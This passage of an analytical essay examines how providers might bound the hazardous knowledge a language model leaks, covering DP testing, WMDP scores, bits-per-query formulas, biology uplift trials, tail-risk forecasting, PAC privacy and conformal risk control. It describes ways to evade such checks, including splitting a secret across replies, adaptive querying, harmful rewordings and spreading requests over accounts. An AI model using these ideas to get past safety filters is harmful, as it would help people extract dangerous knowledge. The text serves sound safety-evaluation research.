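Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, ask how many samples are needed to verify a DP claim from outside. Their tester can run the algorithm on any database any number of times. It must accept an algorithm that is private and reject one that is far from private, in each case at least two-thirds of the time.

Verifying that an algorithm is private is provably at least as hard as breaking its privacy. Suppose an algorithm's outputs follow distribution P on one database and Q on its neighbour, and the two differ enough that a privacy tester should reject the algorithm. The tester must also accept an algorithm that ignores its data and always uses P, since it is perfectly private. The tester can only tell the two algorithms apart by distinguishing samples of Q from samples of P, which is also what an attacker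 wants to do. The attacker therefore needs no more samples than the tester does.

Without any information about the algorithm, no number of samples can verify pure ε-DP, because a violation may be too rare to appear. Verifying (ε, δ)-DP is possible, but the number of samples needed for each database grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, which is around 10^2,500 for replies of 500 tokens. If the tester has a full but untrusted description of the output probabilities, the number of samples Gilbert and McMillan's method needs grows with the square root of the number of possible outputs, which is still around 10^1,250.

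A more practical option is to accept a guarantee that can fail for a small share of outputs and a small share of databases. Even then, the tester needs about 1/δ² samples per database, or about a trillion when δ is one in a million.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that estimating ε from samples requires some assumption about the algorithm. *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) improves the statistics with a confidence band around the curve that relates the two kinds of guessing error. The band is valid for a finite number of samples.

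Checking whether an algorithm is differentially private is hard in general, even with access to the algorithm itself. *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP^#P-complete, so an efficient method that works for every algorithm is very unlikely to exist. The hospital avoids this problem because its mechanism was simple enough to prove private before anyone used it. A language model trained in the ordinary way lacks the simple structure that made that proof possible.

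### Multiple-choice tests

Measures of hazardous knowledge lack even the comparison that DP audits provide. The easiest measure to use is a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, the public dataset that Glukhov and colleagues used. It is quick, gives the same score each time, and doesn't require anyone to write out a dangerous procedure.

The score measures whether a model can recognise a correct answer, not how much its replies would teach someone. A model may choose the right option by ruling out the others, without being able to explain the step. It is more worrying when a model scores poorly but its replies could still teach someone a lot. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, unlearning nearly halved a model's WMDP score, but their attack remained about as effective as before.

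A choice among four options also conveys far less information than a written explanation of the same topic. A low score is a reason to look further, but a provider couldn't deduct it from a hazard budget.

### Privacy loss against a fixed list of attacks

Another approach keeps the DP formula but drops the requirement to cover every attack. *Framework for Privacy-Preserving Synthesis of Textual Data* (Stomakhin, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, applies this approach to medical notes and social media posts. Stomakhin considers DP's worst-case assumptions too cautious for this purpose and instead imagines the attacker as a journalist who knows a few of the people in the data and some general statistics.

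An attack function takes a text and returns something simpler, such as whether a certain phrase appears in it. For an attack f, the privacy loss at result z is

ln( Pr[f(M(x)) = z] / Pr[f(M(x′)) = z] ).

An attack's output has far fewer possible values than the full text, so an analyst can estimate its distribution from a reasonable number of samples. The resulting ε and δ describe how much that attack could reveal. Stomakhin found the method harder to apply to text from ordinary language models, where the evaluation raised methodological problems.

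The result is a true limit only for the listed attacks. Processing a text can't increase its privacy loss, so the loss for any one attack is at most the loss for the full text, and may be much lower. For example, an attack that searches replies for "180 degrees" would miss the same temperature written as "40 degrees above the melting point of the alloy" or given in Fahrenheit.

A provider also cannot safely add up the results of an attack that reads one reply at a time. If one reply is a random string R and another is S XOR R, where S is the secret, the attack would find nothing in either reply, though together they reveal S. A holder of medical notes may have a fair idea of what a journalist would try, but a poisoner can choose a method after finding out which ones the provider tested.

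### Counting bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to turn measured leakage into the minimum number of queries that an attack needs. Their formula is

N = log₂(1/ε) / I.

Here ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, not the ε of DP. I is the mutual information, in bits, between what the attacker sees in one reply and what the attacker wants to know. For a 1% chance of failure, a leak of 0.01 bits per query gives N = 664, and a leak of 0.1 bits gives 66. If the formula held for every attack, a provider could end each conversation before it reached N queries.

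Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attackers tried to recover hidden instructions, obtain harmful replies or restore text that a model had unlearned. They needed about a thousand queries when they could see only the answer, about a hundred when they could also see the token probabilities, and a few dozen when they could see the model's written reasoning. For attackers who adapted their queries, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed, as the formula predicts.

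This is useful evidence about what a provider should hide. But the formula works as a safety limit only if queries are independent and identically distributed, each a fresh draw from the same source. Queries in hazardous conversations don't meet that assumption. For example, R and S XOR R each have I = 0, so the formula would allow unlimited queries, even though two are enough to recover S.

The formula can also fail when the assumption holds. Suppose the target is a yes/no fact, both answers are equally likely, and a single reply reveals it with certainty. Then I is 1 bit, and for a 1% chance of failure the formula requires seven queries, although one is plainly enough. The proof starts from a standard result, Fano's inequality, which actually gives

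N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I,

where H(T) is the attacker's initial uncertainty about the target and h(ε) is the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability ε. For this target the top line is 0.92 bits, so a leak of 0.01 bits per query guarantees only that the attacker needs 92 queries, not 664. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula is sound for targets with many possible values, such as a long hidden text, as long as the queries meet the assumption.

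The estimate of I can also be too low. Kaneko and Baldwin train a neural network to estimate it, using three methods that each give a lower bound, and take the highest. They call this conservative, but underestimating the leak is dangerous for a provider. If the true leak is 0.1 bits and the estimate is 0.05, the formula gives 133 queries instead of 66.

### Trials with people

Researchers can avoid these proxies by giving some people access to a model and others only the internet, then comparing what the two groups achieve. They usually call the difference uplift, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

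*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, they worked on tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

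This result leaves open whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models got further through the individual steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that access raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4.

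The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without. The study was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

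| Study | Participants | Outcome | Ratio, with models to without | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, later analysis | 153 | Success on a typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

Both studies used models from about the same period, so the gap probably comes more from the tasks and how people used the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices because experts write the questions, while novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often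 did better than novices using them.

Other recent trials asked people to write plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had experts grade attack plans written by non-experts. The experts did not know who had used a model. The researchers confirmed a material improvement for radiological weapons, but not for the other CBRN types (chemical, biological and nuclear).

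*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the new Beam model or the existing Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the sample was small, included a significant outlier and produced no statistically significant result, but concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because a small sample can miss a large difference, and comparing two models doesn't show what either adds to an internet search.

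Trials also go out of date quickly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of the laboratory trial by one of its researchers. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. According to the account, a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, so it may underestimate what a more practised user could do.

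*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same trial and suggests that newer models would have helped more. It looks at a step where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any practical work. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 participants with models who reached this step had asked for the right materials, and only 12 then succeeded, so the obstacle seemed to be a lack of hands-on skill. But laboratory notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

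### From eight weeks to one answer

A provider couldn't work out how much to deduct for a single reply even from a large trial with current models. In the laboratory trial, participants with access to models each sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the study, and the trial compared access to all of those replies with access to none.

If such a trial found that access raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, dividing by 850 replies would give about 0.012 points per reply. The advice on which pieces of DNA to use would then count the same as a reply about labelling tubes. A questioner who needed only that advice could get it and be counted as having gained just 0.012 points.

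It is hard to separate the two using the trial data. People who received good advice may also have asked better questions or been better in the laboratory, so the 41% success rate doesn't show how much the advice alone helped. The number of replies isn't a good guide either, since Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, the one task they analysed this way.

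To measure the effect of individual replies, researchers would have to randomise each one. Some trials outside biology do something similar. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), software randomly chose the type of review students got after each practice conversation, a median of seven times per student. AI feedback combined with reflection on individual remarks raised students' ratings of how much they had learned by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29).

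This works because students can rate each practice as soon as it ends. In the laboratory, the outcome comes weeks later and depends on hundreds of other replies. If one reply raised the chance of success from 5% to 6%, a trial would need about 8,000 people who received that reply and 8,000 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would estimate the effect of only one reply, at one point in one procedure, while the provider needs an estimate for every new reply before sending it.

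## What averages leave out

Trials and test suites produce averages, which can make the less dangerous of two leaks look worse. Geoffrey Smith, who proposed min-entropy leakage, gives an example with two programs that each hold a random 64-bit secret. One prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The other always prints the secret's last nine bits.

| Program | Average leakage (mutual information) | Usual result | Chance of guessing the secret afterwards |
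|---|---:|---|---:|
| Divisibility | 8.17 bits | Reveals 0.19 bits, seven times in eight | 1 in 8 |
| Nine-bit | 9 bits | Reveals 9 bits every time | 1 in 2^55 |

The divisibility program reveals all 64 bits in one case in eight, which accounts for 8 of its 8.17 bits of average leakage. A provider that deducted average leakage from a hazard budget would deduct more for the nine-bit program, even though that program leaves about 36 quadrillion possible secrets.

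A low average does limit the chance of guessing a secret, but only loosely. By Fano's inequality, if the average leakage about a random 64-bit secret is 9 bits, the chance of guessing it is at most about (9 + 1)/64, or 16%. The actual chance could be anywhere from 1 in 2^55 to roughly that level. The range is just as wide for hazards. A model that leaks an average of 1 bit about the 40-bit, ten-step procedure might be revealing the whole procedure to one questioner in 40.

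### Failures too rare for a test to find

Suppose a model reveals something dangerous on a fraction p of prompts. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. So if n tests find no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

To certify a rate below one in a million, the provider needs about three million tests without a failure. One failure raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6 in a million. The model must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly one in a million, it passes 5% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time it needs a rate of about one in 58 million. If an automated judge misses half the failures, the limit after n tests without a detected failure doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

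A popular service can produce many harmful replies even if only one in a million is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at this rate, a million queries a day would produce an average of one harmful reply a day. A billion queries would produce an average of 1,000.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Testing a model on three million questions from ordinary customers gives little evidence of what a chemist with bad intentions could extract. 3,000 prompts with 1,000 rewordings each are not three million independent tests, because the rewordings of one prompt may all pass or fail together.

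### Questioners who don't send average prompts

To measure how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had one model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no jailbreaking tricks, and estimated how often several small open models would give a harmful reply. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Ordinary sampling confirmed the high estimates, but the tiny ones are much harder to check.

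Repeating a request has a similar effect. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely reply to each of 313 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one reply per request would have missed the difference. Some of the increase may come from the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, through that error alone, mark 63% of the requests as failures.

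An average over separate prompts also doesn't account for a questioner who uses one reply to choose the next prompt. Suppose a model answers questions on 1,000 specialised topics, and only one of them leads to the ten-step procedure. A tester who picks topics at random would measure an average leakage of 0.04 bits per prompt. But a questioner could ask which topic covers the procedure, get a reply that reveals none of the steps, and then ask about that topic. The two replies together leak 40 bits, 500 times the 0.08 bits expected from the average. DP accounting avoids this error because its cap on each loss must hold after every possible set of earlier replies.

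Finally, an average depends on a prior that the questioner may not share. *Belief in Information Flow* treats an attacker's probabilities as subjective beliefs, because there is no general reason to assume they match the true distribution. Someone who already knows the first 55 bits of Smith's secret can get the rest from the nine-bit program, though its average leakage under the provider's assumptions would still be 9 bits. Someone who knows the secret isn't divisible by 8 learns nothing from the divisibility program. The average ranks the two programs correctly for these two people, but a provider usually doesn't know who is asking.

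### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviour without running millions of tests. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is useful even for prompts that have never produced a failure. A probability of 10^−4 is more worrying than one of 10^−8, though both prompts would probably pass a single test.

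Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, to suggest that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−β).

They fit C and β to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10^−6, and one in 1,000 reaches 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. But the forecast is sensitive to the starting figures. If one prompt in 1,000 reached only 10^−4.5, the forecast for 100,000 would fall to 0.3%.

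To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time.

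The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but an error of a factor of 3,000 would be unacceptable in a safety limit.

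Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes every paraphrase. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the worst probability would exceed 50%.

All of this assumes that the prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who don't adapt, and deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

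Angell and colleagues later found a way to estimate small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, but it requires access to the model's weights.

These estimates also accurately predicted the worst risk among held-out prompts. However, the rewordings were divided at random, so nearly every request in the held-out group had already appeared in the first group in different words. Predicting the risk from new requests would be harder.

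*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's replies. The method keeps the prompts with the most extreme replies, explores similar prompts, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, six stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. The researchers applied it to extremely long and repetitive replies, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the results changed substantially when the researchers used a different one. They warn against using the probabilities to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

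### Random differential privacy

Some privacy guarantees explicitly replace the worst-case requirement with a weaker one. Random differential privacy requires the usual DP inequality only for likely pairs of neighbouring datasets. Rubinstein and Aldà (2017), in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, show how to achieve it without calculating a query's true sensitivity. The analyst draws m pairs of neighbouring datasets from a chosen distribution, measures how much the answer changes for each pair, and uses one of the largest changes as the sensitivity. For a new pair from the same distribution, the DP inequality then holds with probability at least 1 − γ.

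This makes some unbounded data usable. Suppose a bank publishes the average time its customers take to default on a loan. Like the town's total income, this average has no finite sensitivity. But if the bank has 1,000 customers and their times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years, replacing one customer changes the average by more than 5.5 days only 5% of the time. The bank can use 5.5 days as the sensitivity with γ = 5%. The guarantee may fail for customers with exceptionally long times, who affect the average most.

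Noise based on measured sensitivity can also be much smaller than noise based on a proven bound. In one experiment, Rubinstein and Aldà trained a simple classifier and measured a sensitivity of about 0.01, while the proven bound exceeded 20. Some of that 2,000-fold gap may come from a loose proof rather than from rare datasets with high sensitivity.

Their theorem requires about 1,300 sampled pairs for γ = 5%, but about nine trillion for γ = one in a million. A simpler argument requires only about a million pairs for the smaller γ. If the analyst uses the largest of m sampled changes, a new pair's change is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1, so it is the largest with probability at most 1/(m + 1).

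Everything depends on sampling from the right distribution. If the real data's distribution differs from the assumed one by τ nats per record, Rubinstein and Aldà's bound on γ increases by

√((n + 1)τ/2),

where n is the number of records. For 1,000 records, a difference of just 0.0001 nats raises γ from 5% to 27%.

A provider could apply the same idea to hazards by sampling prompts and charging every reply the largest leakage it finds. That charge would be high enough for all but a fraction γ of prompts from the same source, but a poisoner would look for prompts in that fraction.

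### PAC privacy

PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy assumes that the secret data come from a known distribution. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) describes a game in which a user draws a dataset at random, processes it and sends the output to an attacker. The attacker knows the distribution and the procedure, and has unlimited computing power. The procedure is private if no attacker can achieve a stated goal, such as reconstructing the data to within a certain error, with probability 1 − δ or more.

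To enforce this, the data holder limits the mutual information between the data and the output to B nats. If the attacker's best chance of success is p₀ before seeing the output and p afterwards, then

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ B.

If an attacker starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether someone is in the data, B = 1/4 limits their chance of success to 84%, and B = 1/1,024 limits it to 52%.

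The data holder can set the noise by running the procedure on many simulated datasets from the assumed distribution and measuring how much the outputs vary. If the output is one number with variance V, adding normally distributed noise with variance V/(2B) is enough. The data holder doesn't have to prove a bound on the sensitivity, which Xiao and Devadas note is NP-hard to calculate in general.

Mutual information is an average, so a limit on it doesn't by itself rule out rare disclosures. At B = 1/1,024, a procedure could, one time in 710, reveal outright whether someone is in the data. The normal noise doesn't leak in this way, but another mechanism with the same B might.

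Adding up the mutual information from separate outputs isn't safe either, because the sum would miss a secret S split between a random R and S XOR R, which reveal S only when combined. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) solves this for questioners who choose each query based on earlier answers. Previous results for such questioners either gave bounds that grew with the square of the number of queries or needed as much noise as a worst-case guarantee.

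Their system calculates what an ideal attacker would believe after each reply and uses this to set the noise for the next one. Each reply then leaks at most b nats on average given the earlier ones, so T replies leak at most bT nats on average. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, the system was 87.79% accurate with b = 2^−32. With this b, an attacker who makes a million queries can correctly guess whether an image was in the training data at most 51.08% of the time.

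*SIMD-PAC-DB (2026)* uses the same rule for database queries. However, *Residual-PAC Privacy (2025)* notes that adding mutual information limits gives a conservative bound, and that the loss of usefulness compounds.

Zhu and colleagues' linear rule holds for adaptive questioners, as a hazard budget requires, but its assumptions don't suit hazardous knowledge. They draw the secret training set from only 128 possibilities, so the system can track the probability of each. The system returns one label from a fixed list, not free text. They also assume that the attacker learns about the secret only through the replies, whereas a would-be poisoner can consult a library or another company's model.

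### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose a safety threshold that keeps the average loss below a level α. Suppose a provider has n test conversations and a filter that ends a conversation when its risk score exceeds λ. Each conversation has a loss between 0 and 1, which can only increase as λ rises and the filter allows more. The provider chooses the highest λ for which

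(1 + L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where L_i(λ) is the loss in conversation i. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the next conversation. The expected loss in that conversation is then at most α, provided it is exchangeable with the test conversations, meaning that all n + 1 could have occurred in any order with equal probability. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, use this method to decide when to stop an AI agent, based on a ledger of the harm from all its actions so far.

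With 999 test conversations and α = 1%, the filter can let through at most nine with a loss of 1. For α = one in a million, the provider needs at least 999,999 conversations and no losses. That is about a third of the three million tests needed under the 3/n rule, because the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee averages over all the test sets the provider might have drawn, and does not give 95% confidence in the threshold actually chosen.

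The method treats a whole conversation as one case, so it can handle questions that depend on earlier replies. But the test conversations have to include people who adapt in the same way as later users. Someone who studies the filter after the provider has set it is no longer exchangeable with the people in the test. The guarantee also doesn't help if someone collects a six-step procedure through six accounts, because each conversation may have a loss of zero.

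### What averages are good for

The main advantage of averages is that a provider can calculate them for its actual model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. OpenAI, where they work, reports that this improved its estimates of how often undesired behaviour would occur and revealed new kinds of misbehaviour before release. Eshra and colleagues note that the method becomes less precise as the behaviour gets rarer.

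These estimates suit ordinary users. A nurse who asks about a dose isn't searching for the prompt most likely to produce a dangerous mistake, so the failure rate in similar conversations is a reasonable guide to the nurse's own risk. Expected failures also add up, even when failures cluster, so if one conversation in 10,000 fails, a million similar conversations will have 100 failures on average.

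Averages can also help a provider decide where to focus its effort. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability (2026)* found that failure rates could differ by a factor of 2.4 even among models with accuracies above 99.9%. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing test attacks. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% if they had always chosen the model that was usually better. When the options differed by a factor of more than 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

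With enough tests, a provider can support the claim that a new model fails less often than the old one on the same kind of traffic, or that fewer than one in a million conversations like last month's reveal a listed fact. The provider can't conclude from these tests that no questioner will obtain the fact, or that 100 replies together reveal at most 100 times as much information as the average reply.

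If leakage can't be negative, the average limits how many people can learn far more than average. At most one questioner in 100 can receive 100 times the average or more. But among a million questioners, that could still be 10,000 people, including every poisoner.
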